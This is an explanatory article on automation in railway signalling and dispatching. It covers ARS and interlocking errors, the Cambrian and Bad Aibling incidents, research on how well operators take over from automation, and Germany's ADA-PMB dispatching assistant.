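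Data errors are more dangerous in the interlocking than in ARS, because no further system underneath can catch them. Bickell describes an example at Milton Keynes in 2008, after engineers had renewed the signalling. A driver waiting to leave the station saw the signal turn green for a moment, although another train was visible in the section ahead. Some data were missing where several interlockings met, and the designer, the design checker and the tester had all failed to notice.

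### Speed limits that vanished overnight

A person who checks software's work is a safeguard only if they have an independent source of information. Signallers on the Cambrian lines in Wales lacked one in 2017, when automation failed to restore some speed limits. RAIB's official report, *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), describes the incident, which did not involve route setting.

These lines have no signals beside the track. A computer in the control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which the driver reads on a screen. Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force at the time, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed longer to see a train coming.

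Shortly after 11 pm on 19 October, the computer restarted itself because of a conflict over which train had permission to use a piece of track. It restarted 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to unusual events like this. Each restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the computer's memory, and a separate server was supposed to send them back automatically. This time the server failed to do so, probably because its database was corrupted.

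Before letting trains run again, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The two matched, so the signallers believed the restrictions were in force. But the part of the server's software that had failed also updated the screen, which still showed the situation before the restart. The same failure unlocked the button for resuming the service, which should have stayed locked if anything was missing.

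Four trains ran over the line the next morning without the speed restrictions. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a problem with the information on his screen. Nobody was hurt.

The supplier had designed the server to a lower safety standard than the computer that controlled the trains, which had a target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The signallers' check was meant to make up the difference, but it could do so only if it was independent of the server.

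An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose the server fails to send the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and signallers overlook a visible gap in the list one time in 100. If these failures are independent, both occur after one restart in 100,000, or about once in 9,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the fault that stops the server also makes the list look complete, signallers can't detect the gap however carefully they check, and trains run without the restrictions about once in 90 years.

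The screen showed a small sign of the fault. After a normal restart, the flags marking the restrictions turned red, disappeared, and came back in green one at a time. When RAIB reproduced the fault, the flags all came back at once, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room, but staff did not normally work there and would probably not have understood it.

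The supplier could have avoided the problem by storing the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. It had done this on a French high-speed line with a similar system, mainly because the signallers there had no terminal for making the check. Network Rail and an independent assessor had reviewed the Cambrian design without noticing the weakness. RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupted, because staff had deleted or overwritten the relevant records while restoring the system. Stewart (2024), in *RAIB Report*, records that the regulator closed two of RAIB's five recommendations in March 2024, over six years after the incident.

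### When ARS and the signaller have different plans

If a signaller forgets about a train, ARS still sets its route, so the train proceeds instead of waiting at a red signal. This usually helps, because most trains should proceed, but it is a problem when the signaller needs to hold a train for a reason that is not in the timetable.

Suppose a signaller agrees on the telephone that a maintenance crew can go onto the track, then turns to another call before placing the reminder that protects them. Under manual control, no train can approach on a new route until the signaller sets one, and doing so gives him a chance to remember the crew. ARS may request the route within ten seconds, and the interlocking allows it because its equipment detects nothing on the track. Railway rules contain other precautions for people on the track, so one lapse alone should not cause an accident, but ARS removes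 a chance for the signaller to notice it.

Most conflicts of this kind only cause delays. In Balfe's example, a signaller's two reminders came just too late, but the signaller had not forgotten anything and ARS had followed its rules. Someone counting errors might reasonably record none, although the signaller's plan had failed.

Controlling ARS also gives signallers new things to forget. A signaller who uses a reminder to hold back a train has to remove the reminder later, and one who takes a train out of ARS has to route it by hand. If they forget, the train will stay where it is. These mistakes are hardly possible without ARS, and a count of wrongly set routes would not include them.

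At Motts Lane, Network Rail found that the automatic and manual controls for trains making a stop conflicted. For the same train making the same stop, the crossing light stayed red for 44 seconds if the signaller set the route early, but for at least 90 seconds if ARS set it. The signaller had no indication that letting ARS set the route would change how long the light stayed red at a crossing 700 metres away.

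None of the four official investigations attributes an accident to ARS acting before a signaller could stop it. The evidence for these errors comes mainly from signallers' own accounts and a few recordings, which show that the errors occur but not how often.

### When the signaller has to bypass the interlocking

The Czech researchers would leave some commands to people, including permission to pass a red signal. Signallers seldom need to give this permission, and when they do, something has usually gone wrong already.

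On 9 February 2016, a signaller at Bad Aibling in Bavaria did this twice for the same train, which then collided head-on with another on a single-track line. Twelve people died, one of them two months later. Grippenkoven, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues put the number of injured at 90 in *Maßnahmen gegen menschliche Fehler im Bahnbetrieb*. Germany's federal accident investigators give the official account in *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling*.

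The two trains should have passed each other at Kolbermoor, the next station, where one was already waiting. The other left Bad Aibling at 06:43, more than five minutes late. The waiting train left Kolbermoor on time at 06:45, and the two collided less than two minutes later.

The equipment on this line protects against such collisions. When a signaller sets a route onto the single track, the equipment locks the line in that direction until the train has passed, and no signal will clear for a train coming the other way. Tests after the accident showed that this protection worked. But when the signal at Bad Aibling did not clear, the signaller used a substitute signal, an extra light that tells the driver to pass a signal at red. He used another further along the line.

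The signaller evidently believed that the track was free. Since the protection was working, the signal had most likely stayed red because he had already set the opposing train's route. To someone who has overlooked that route, a signal that stays red looks faulty, and signallers normally respond to a faulty signal by using a substitute signal.

The equipment did not prevent his mistake because it did not check, for either substitute signal, whether a train was coming the other way. For the first signal, it required only that the points could not move, and for the second, only that a train was waiting in the section before the signal.

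The control panel also gave him little help. It had no arrows to show the direction in which the line was locked. When a train entered one part of a section, the panel lit up only that part, although the whole section was closed to other trains. A railway instruction of 1984 called for a separate control for the signaller to change the line's direction, but it had to be added to older equipment only as funds allowed. The equipment at Bad Aibling, which dated from 1977, never received one.

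The investigators attributed the collision at Bad Aibling to several mistakes by the signaller. They listed incomplete information from the equipment, rules that were hard to apply and poor local instructions as contributing factors. Signallers there had used substitute signals 12 times in three months, including twice on the day of the accident, each time for an understandable reason. The investigators did not find that the signaller had been using them carelessly. He had passed the required training, and his supervisor had observed him ten times in each of the previous two years, two more than the rules required.

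The signaller recognised the danger while there was still a chance to stop the trains. He made an emergency call and repeated it when neither driver responded. Both times he pressed the wrong one of two emergency keys, so his calls went to neighbouring signallers and maintenance staff instead of the drivers. In training, signallers had practised the call to drivers in calm conditions and had only discussed the other call.

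Automation seems to have played no part. Members of the Bundestag wrote in a question to the German government that, according to their information, this stretch of line had automatic route setting. But the investigators describe a signaller who pressed two buttons for each route, and they do not list automation among the causes. Even if the line did have automatic route setting, the substitute signals were manual.

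### More automation or better safeguards?

The Tempi accident provides the better argument for automation. Equipment that sets a whole route at once prevents a signaller from forgetting a pair of points. Larissa had such equipment, but the signaller did not use it. Installing more of it would not have helped unless the railway also made sure that signallers used it and could rely on it.

Accou describes years of decay and staff shortages on the Greek railway after the economic crisis of 2010, with no preventive maintenance of important signalling equipment. Where equipment keeps breaking down, signallers have to go back to manual methods, often when they also have the most calls to deal with. Automation then removes errors while the equipment works, but leaves signallers to do the most dangerous work by hand when it fails.

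At Bad Aibling, ARS might have prevented the original mistake. It would have compared the two trains and could have kept the punctual one waiting at Kolbermoor. If it had sent that train first, the late one would have stayed at a red signal while ARS repeated its route request every ten seconds. ARS could not have given a substitute signal, because it can only request routes through the interlocking.

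But eventually someone would have wondered why the signal was still red. A signaller who mistook the red signal for a fault could have used the substitute signal with ARS, just as he did without it. ARS might even have made this mistake more likely, because he would not have set the opposing train's route himself and might not have known about it. ARS would probably have made such an accident rarer, but it would not have protected against this misuse of the substitute signal.

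Better safeguards would have addressed the problem more directly. The equipment could block the substitute signal while the line is locked for an opposing train. A complete display would make the conflict easier to see, and a single emergency key that reached everyone nearby would remove the need to choose between keys under pressure.

Substitute signals exist for times when the equipment is not working. If a false indication locks the line, a stricter safeguard could therefore leave trains stranded until somebody has checked the track. The article in System Bahn, written after the Bad Aibling report came out, argues that safety must come first. If strict procedures for rare failures noticeably harm the service, it says, the real problem is that failures are too frequent.

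The figures from Bad Aibling support this. Twelve uses in three months is about one a week. If a stricter procedure added a hypothetical ten minutes each time, it would cause about ten minutes of delay a week. On a railway where signals failed every hour, the same procedure would be very disruptive, and staff would be tempted to find ways round it.

Both accidents therefore support better safeguards, and Tempi also supports greater use of automation. If money is short, the safeguards should come first, because they still help when the automation is switched off or broken. In *Increase Safety in Regional Networks with Decentralization*, Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano propose a more independent kind of route setting to reduce accidents on regional lines, but they have not yet shown that it would have prevented any.

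### What is known about error rates?

The best evidence would be the number of mistakes signallers make per thousand routes at each level of automation, with similar trains and disruption. The studies with the most relevant figures do not include this number. Balfe's simulator scored signallers on minutes of delay, which do not distinguish a forgotten route from a deliberate but poor choice. The Czech researchers counted how many commands came from software and from people, but not how many were wrong.

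Even if someone had counted errors in Balfe's experiment, it would have been too small to settle the matter. With six signallers and an average of 31 routes each, the experiment included only about 186 routes that signallers set by hand while using ARS. If they had made no mistakes at all, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of routes:

3 ÷ 186 ≈ 1.6 per cent

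That result would fit a true rate of one error in 1,000 routes or one in 100. Under manual control, with about 1,524 routes, the limit on the true rate would be 0.2 per cent. The comparison did not include the situations that matter most, such as passing a train at a red signal.

Accident reports can't fill the gap, because investigators look into collisions and deaths, not the many routes that a signaller would have forgotten and ARS set on time. Since the reports cover some of the errors that remain but none of those that ARS prevents, judging it by accidents alone would make it look worse than it is. The reports also don't give the number of routes set or substitute signals used across a whole network, which is needed to calculate an accident rate.

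A single total count of errors would also be misleading, because an error in a weight may delay trains every day for ten years without endangering anyone, while one mistaken substitute signal can kill people. ARS could remove nine-tenths of errors and leave the risk of a fatal collision almost unchanged, if the interlocking would have made those errors harmless anyway.

ARS very probably reduces forgotten and late routes, because it sets so many routes itself and signallers score better with it than under manual control. It also creates errors that could not occur without it, as the rule at Motts Lane shows. Whether the total number of errors rises or falls probably depends on the quality of the data and how often the signaller has to step in, so it may well differ between control centres.

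Railways could learn more about these errors from records they already keep. The data recorder at Liverpool Street let RAIB time the warning at Motts Lane to within about five seconds. They could use similar records to count how often trains slow down because a route was set late, signallers cancel a route they have just set, or signallers undo a choice made by ARS. Comparing periods with ARS on and off would need care, since signallers tend to switch it off when trains are already running badly. The records would also miss mistakes made in speech, such as a misunderstood permission to depart, so someone would have to listen to a sample of the calls.

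## How well do operators take over when automation fails?

Laboratory experiments mostly find that the more a machine has been doing, the worse people perform when it suddenly stops. Experiments with professional crews in nuclear control-room simulators have not found this, although researchers dispute whether those experiments tested it properly. Balfe's rail simulator experiment measured how signallers coped when a platform closed, but automatic route setting kept working throughout, so the result does not show how they would manage without it.

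An operator who takes over must notice the failure, work out what state the system is in, and then do by hand what the automation was doing. Automation affects each of these steps differently.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why takeovers are likely to go badly. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its operator.

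A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to automate their work. But designers make mistakes too, and there are always some tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators are left with these tasks, which may have little in common except that they were too difficult for the designer, who may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

One of these leftover tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, which takes practised manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment. Takeovers tend to happen when the plant is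 already running abnormally and the operator needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace experience, since people understand and remember little of what they never apply. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never acquire the skills these plants relied on.

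Even a skilled operator needs time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately after a failure has no time to prepare in this way.

The operator's other remaining task is to monitor the automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

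Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. If software uses more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the software was meant to improve on.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. Bainbridge cited a few studies and examples but did not test this claim, and some parts of the argument apply to signallers better than others. Setting a route takes a couple of clicks, so signallers have little fine manual skill to lose, but deciding which train goes first takes practice. A busy signalling screen also changes constantly, and signallers stay in practice because they regularly have to correct ARS. Bainbridge made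 the same exception for plants with frequent alarms.

### Awareness, complacency and skill

A report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists three problems that often arise in highly automated systems: loss of situation awareness, complacency and the decay of manual skills. An operator can have any one of these problems without the others, although people often treat them as the same.

Suppose ARS suddenly stops setting routes as train 2J18 approaches the junction where it has to cross in front of the express. A signaller who has lost situation awareness may notice straight away that 2J18 has no route, but has to look up where it is going, how late it is and what else is coming. A complacent signaller, who checks the automation too little because it has been reliable, might have known all about 2J18 a few minutes earlier but does not look again until the driver calls. A signaller whose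 skills have decayed sees the problem and knows where the trains are, but hesitates or picks a poor order for them because they have not had to choose one for months.

Operators can lose awareness through complacency, since someone who rarely looks at the screen soon no longer knows what is happening. But they can also lose it while watching attentively, if they only follow what the machine does and make no decisions themselves.

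The three problems also develop at different speeds. Awareness can decline within minutes, complacency usually takes a long run of faultless operation, and skills fade over months or years. An afternoon's experiment can therefore measure awareness fairly well and perhaps create some complacency, but it provides almost no evidence about skill decay, particularly if the participants learned the task that morning.

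### What happens in the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to test how automation affects awareness. An expert system (software that applies rules to reach a decision) gave participants different amounts of help and then failed. People with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people process information less actively when a machine makes the decisions. Workload did not change significantly with the amount of automation, so it does not explain the result.

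Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a wider pattern in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took over later stages, such as making decisions.

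The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results as well, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total number of pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions to compare. If people take over worse at the higher degree of automation in all three pairs, Kendall's tau (τ) is −1. If they take over better in all three, τ is +1. The researchers then averaged τ across experiments.

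| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The results for awareness are much less consistent. Automation reduced awareness in five experiments, had no effect on it in four and improved it in two. One of the improvements was in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested several intermediate degrees of automation in a control task. In that experiment, workload also rose with automation, and performance after a breakdown hardly changed.

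The ranking method loses a lot of information. It treats any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment can easily appear to show no effect. It also ignores the size of an effect, so a two-second delay in taking over counts the same as a two-minute delay if both are significant.

### Does it matter whether the machine decides?

The meta-analysis suggested that automation does the most harm when it chooses what to do as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared systems that choose actions with systems that do not, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far stronger than the −0.34 for all nine experiments with such data. One explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves.

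However, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The idea is plausible and the two results agree, but the −0.90 figure does not come from six independent tests.

If the idea is right, signallers should find it harder to take over from ARS, which chooses between trains, than from auto-routes, where they still make those choices themselves.

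Even if more automation leads to worse takeovers, it may still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more automated system saves 20 minutes of delay a day but adds 600 minutes each time it fails, because the operator takes over badly. It would still reduce total delay if it failed less than once every 30 days. A correlation is therefore not enough to decide whether to automate, because the decision depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does. The calculation would also be very different if a bad takeover could kill someone.

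### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that these results apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. They found little sign of the lumberjack effect in these four experiments, but only one measured performance after a breakdown, so there is little evidence either way.

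For their own evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed older simulator studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, and presented them together. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one from 2009 in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The operators supervised and helped when equipment failed. To find moments when a crew had lost touch with the plant, the researchers reviewed performance data, video, interviews and the notes of an expert who pressed a button whenever this seemed to happen.

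Jamieson and Skraaning identified 17 probable cases in which the crew was out of touch, compared with 127 in which it was in touch. They concluded, after experts had examined the 17 more closely, that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. This suggests that crews can cope with a very highly automated plant. It does not show whether they would have done better with less automation, because the experiment varied the displays, staffing and scenarios but not the level of automation.

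Two experiments from 2002 varied the amount of automation. Both used software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, at a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures in normal operation. Automation had no significant effect on how they dealt with failures, on their awareness or on their workload. The result fits the lumberjack pattern in normal operation but not during failures. However, the experiment was small, the participants worked alone, and they did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

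The argument began with the second experiment, reported by Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, which stopped the software from going on to the next step. Later trouble in the scenario made the same valve matter again, and the crew was expected to isolate it by closing another valve.

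More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the valve, and did not change their workload. Their situation awareness appeared to improve with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Did the automation actually fail?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because a valve had failed rather than the software. To test it properly, the experimenters would have had to switch the software off without warning or make it recommend a wrong step. Software that helps people handle faults might well help them with a stuck valve if it is still working.

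Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers often define failure too narrowly. In real accidents, automation may work exactly as designed but still fail from the operator's point of view, because it acts on a false sensor reading or meets a situation its designers had not planned for.

A stuck valve that stops the software is a realistic problem, and the results are useful to control room designers. But the software had not misled the crews, and its stopping was a clue to the fault. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about silent failures, in which everything looks normal and the operator has to discover that something is wrong.

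Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. This tests whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what the readings were at the time. An operator may know that a valve's position is crucial without knowing that the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning note that in another experiment the measure had responded to changes in the scenario, but this does not answer the objection. The apparent gain in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

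With only eight crews, the study could also have missed a real loss of performance. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. This makes a large effect less likely, at least for this kind of fault.

With more automation, operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures and rated their cooperation with the software as worse. Both effects were statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues think the researchers should have given these ratings more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the operators may have just disliked unfamiliar software. Either explanation is possible, but a designer would want to know why trained crews felt less in control even though their measured performance held up.

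The experiment also did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not have shown the full trade-off, whatever happened with the valve.

### Why might professionals cope better?

Expertise is one likely reason. A student who has practised a task for a few hours has little knowledge to draw on when the software stops, while a licensed operator knows how the plant behaves and can work out its state from a few readings. But professionals may have worked with reliable automation for years, long enough to become complacent or lose skills. Student experiments could therefore exaggerate the loss of awareness and underestimate complacency and skill loss.

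Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often mention operators' loss of awareness, so expertise does not fully protect against it. But these reports rarely include cases where an experienced pilot took over without trouble, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

Nuclear crews also work together. If one operator misses something, a colleague may see it, and the crew can divide the work while someone diagnoses the fault. In many laboratory experiments, the participant works alone. A signaller is somewhere in between, with sole charge of a workstation but colleagues in the room and drivers who will call if they are kept waiting. None of the experiments described here compared individuals with crews on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results is due to teamwork.

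Another difficulty is that complex systems do not have a single degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 nuclear experiment by how automated they were. The plant had interlocks, controllers, protection systems and automatic sequences operating at different times, so the researchers could justify almost any ranking depending on what they counted. Several airlines began with policies that defined fixed levels of automation, but dropped them because pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately.

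Signalling has the same complication, because a signaller can stop ARS at one junction, or for one train, and leave it running elsewhere. Asking how well signallers take over from ARS as a whole is therefore too vague. A signaller who has been routing trains by hand at one junction is probably well prepared for a failure there, but less prepared for one where ARS has been setting the routes.

### Air traffic controllers and imperfect warnings

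Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with a program that warns when aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers performed better with the program than without it when it was reliable. When it made mistakes, they tended to do better without it, as expected from the lumberjack effect.

That second difference was not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one as large 14 per cent of the time. The unreliable program also always came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. The meta-analysis recorded no effect of automation on any measure in this experiment, and Jamieson and Skraaning list it among the evidence against the lumberjack effect. But the difference was in the predicted direction and the group numbered only 20, so the result is inconclusive and hardly counts against the effect.

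The experiment also tested a simpler kind of automation than ARS, one that warned controllers of a conflict but left them to decide how to respond. If people are much more vulnerable to failures when the automation also makes the decisions, the experiment would understate the problem for signallers.

There is little evidence yet about how well controllers take over from newer, more ambitious tools. *Automate to illuminate*, by Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austria's Austro Control, describes software that forecasts how complex traffic will become or helps with decisions. It was published by CANSO, the industry body for air traffic control providers. A few providers have such tools in early operation or in shadow trials, where the software runs alongside controllers' normal work but does not control traffic. Shadow trials can test whether the software's advice is good, but not how well controllers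 would take over, because the controllers never hand any work over to the software.

Trampitsch-Vink says that Austro Control trains its staff for the ways automation can fail, as well as for normal operation. She thinks the harder part is teaching people when to rely on a tool and when to question it. She also wants automation to fall back on cautious, simple rules when it has problems, which she calls graceful degradation. Bainbridge used the same term for a gradual decline in performance and warned against it because operators may not notice the decline. The two views are compatible if the software makes it obvious that it has switched to the simpler rules.

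### What has rail measured?

Balfe compared signallers' work in normal and disrupted running, not before and after a failure of automatic route setting (ARS). A researcher announced the platform closure that caused the disruption, so the signallers did not have to discover it. They could also leave ARS running everywhere else.

The closure resembles some of the failures that Skraaning and Jamieson have in mind, because ARS was working normally in a situation its timetable did not cover. It would have kept sending trains to the closed platform if the signallers had not stopped it. So the experiment shows that signallers can correct ARS when they know it is about to go wrong. It does not test whether they would notice the problem by themselves, or whether they could manage the whole workstation if ARS stopped.

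Different failures would give a signaller very different clues:

| What goes wrong | Example | What the signaller could notice |
|---|---|---|
| ARS stops working | It requests no more routes | Trains start to run out of green signals |
| ARS has the wrong data | The timetable does not show that a train has a tight turnround | Nothing unusual, as the order of trains looks reasonable |
| Equipment on the track fails | An empty section shows as occupied | The section stays occupied after a train has left it |
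| The plan changes | A platform closes | A phone call, then ARS sending trains to the wrong place |

A complete stop of ARS is probably the easiest failure to detect. Signallers already look for trains that are running short of green signals, and a driver left waiting at a red one will call. Wrong data are much harder to spot, because ARS carries on setting routes. The failure on the Cambrian lines involved a different system, but it was also hard to spot because the signallers' screen looked normal.

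A complete stop would be harder to manage than to notice. Signallers in Balfe's experiment set 31 routes per half-hour with ARS and 254 under manual control. If ARS stopped and the signaller took two minutes to react, the routes it would have set in that time would be waiting:

2 × (254 − 31) / 30 ≈ 15 routes

The signaller would then have to clear this backlog while setting a new route every seven seconds. Bainbridge's process operators took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for the plant before a shift. In that time, a signaller at this workstation would need to set about 127 routes. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a signaller who has been watching ARS already knows something about the traffic, and not every late route would delay a train. Even so, the signallers' good results under manual control do not prove that they could switch to it suddenly, because they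 began each manual session in the experiment knowing that they would have to set every route themselves.

Unlike a pilot, a signaller can usually let everything stop, because the interlocking holds the trains at red signals. This gives the signaller time to think, but the resulting delays can take hours to clear. The interlocking gives less protection when the signaller has to bypass it.

Balfe's experiment already had the conditions needed to test takeover directly. If ARS had stopped without warning in some sessions and the auto-routes in others, the researchers could have measured how long signallers took to notice and to set the right routes, and how much delay built up. They could also have seen whether signallers who had been using auto-routes recovered faster, as they should if making the decisions keeps people prepared. A single session could not have shown the effect of skill decay.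 That would require comparing signallers who regularly route trains by hand with others who have relied on ARS for years.

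## What changes when software also decides the order of trains?

British ARS already decides the order of trains, but it compares them in pairs and only when one of them needs its next route. Newer software plans the order of all the trains in an area 20 or 30 minutes ahead, and can also change which tracks they use. Until now, dispatchers have made these decisions. Germany's version, ADA-PMB, only gives advice, and trains around Frankfurt followed about 70 per cent of it in the one published count. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) want software at each set of points to make such decisions by itself, but in early 2025 they had not yet built a prototype.

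### Advice, veto and autonomy

When software only follows a plan, a signaller can check the routes it sets against that plan. If the timetable sends train 2J18 onto the branch but the software sets the route straight on, something is wrong. Once the software can also change the plan, this check shows only that the software is carrying out its own decision. Someone has to judge the new plan itself to find out whether the decision was sensible.

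The dispatcher's influence depends on what happens if they do nothing. Suppose the software works out that express A should go through a junction before stopping train B, although the plan has B first. The dispatcher is on the telephone until both trains have passed.

Suppose train B is due to go first, the software decides that train A should, and the operator doesn't respond in time. If the software only recommends changes, B still goes first, so good advice can go unused. If it acts unless stopped, as ARS does, A goes first, even if the decision is a bad one. Software that acts alone would also send A first, but nobody would expect to review the decision. People would set its priorities in advance and deal with its breakdowns.

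### How ADA-PMB works out its advice

DB InfraGO's dispatchers already had software that detects conflicts, but they resolved them from experience or with standard plans. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how ADA-PMB suggests solutions.

The program takes its data from the control centres: a detailed map of the tracks and signals, a list of closed sections, the timetable, the trains' latest positions and the routes already set. It uses this data to make a snapshot of the traffic and list the paths and speeds open to each train. A train may have to stop at any main signal and start again, so even one stretch between two signals can give ten possible speed profiles. Five trains with ten profiles each have 100,000 combinations, before the program considers their order or tracks.

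It then looks for the combination with the least delay. In simplified form, it minimises

total = sum of (priority of the train × its delay at each stop)

The solution must also meet constraints, for example that two trains can't occupy the same section at once and that no train can use a closed track. The program therefore resolves together all the conflicts it can predict, without creating new ones inside its area.

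ADA-PMB removes one weakness of ARS. In the earlier example with a third train, C, ARS sent A first, although this caused more total delay, because it never compares A with C. ADA-PMB would add up the delays of all three trains and send B first, provided C's delay fell within the area and period it covers.

The solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, has 60 seconds. It may not find the best plan in that time, but it also calculates a limit that no plan can beat. Suppose the best plan so far has a weighted delay of 50 minutes, and the solver has proved that none can have less than 46. The gap is then:

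(50 − 46) / 50 = 8 per cent

ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the gap is 10 per cent or less. Because the trains have moved during the calculation, it compares the plan with their current positions before showing any advice.

The proof covers only what is in the data. ADA-PMB does not take into account whether two trains need the same vehicles or crew, partly because the data are unavailable. It could therefore miss B's tight turnround, as ARS did in the earlier example, and the small gap would make its answer look better than it was.

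The time limit also restricts the size of each area, so neighbouring areas run separate copies of the program. If one copy plans for one train to overtake another, the next area will receive those trains in a different order. The copies therefore share their expected arrivals and use them in their next calculations. Because the copies aren't synchronised, their plans may take several rounds to agree.

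### From the dispatcher's screen to the signal

The advice appears in a separate window beside the dispatcher's main screens. It names the trains and the place, and shows how much time is left to act. The dispatcher must find the same trains on the main system, decide whether the advice makes sense, and telephone the signaller, who checks that the move is safe and carries it out. The dispatcher can also send the developers anonymous feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

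Zieger and Richta consider this procedure unsatisfactory. The assistant was meant for situations with many conflicts, but dispatchers then have no time for all the searching and telephoning, so some advice goes unused.

In the planned version, a warning sign appears on the main screen at the point where the trains will meet. The dispatcher clicks on it and accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the dispatcher accepts, the suggestion goes to the signaller's screen, where the signaller can also accept or reject it. The two need to talk only if they disagree.

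Some lines have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, the software has sent its advice straight to signallers since 2025. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, the signaller there makes the decision, checks that it is safe and carries it out. Nobody else reviews the advice before it reaches the signaller. The software did not remove a second person, because these signallers were already doing the dispatcher's job as well as their own.

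The planned screens could weaken the double check elsewhere. At present, a dispatcher has to explain a change to the signaller, who may know of a reason against it. If each instead approves the change by pressing a button, the dispatcher may rely on the signaller to spot problems, while the signaller assumes the dispatcher has already checked. The second approval also adds little if both see the same incomplete data.

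### What the pilots found

The first pilot, which has since ended, began in 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, where the trains all run at similar speeds. Frankfurt to Hanau followed in November 2022 and was the first area with fast, slow and freight trains together. By November 2025, ADA-PMB was in use in four regions: around Frankfurt, from Stuttgart to Plochingen, from Munich to Lindau, and in North Rhine-Westphalia.

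The published results come from the Frankfurt area and concern advice on which train should go first where lines merge. Richta (2025), who leads the team behind ADA-PMB, counted 7,183 cases in which the advice was followed and 3,048 in which it was not:

7,183 / (7,183 + 3,048) ≈ 70 per cent

The average share of advice that dispatchers followed may overstate how often it changed their minds, because a case presumably still counts as following the advice if the dispatcher would have sent the express first anyway. The average also doesn't separate quiet periods from busy ones, although Zieger and Richta's account suggests that dispatchers follow less of the advice when they are busy.

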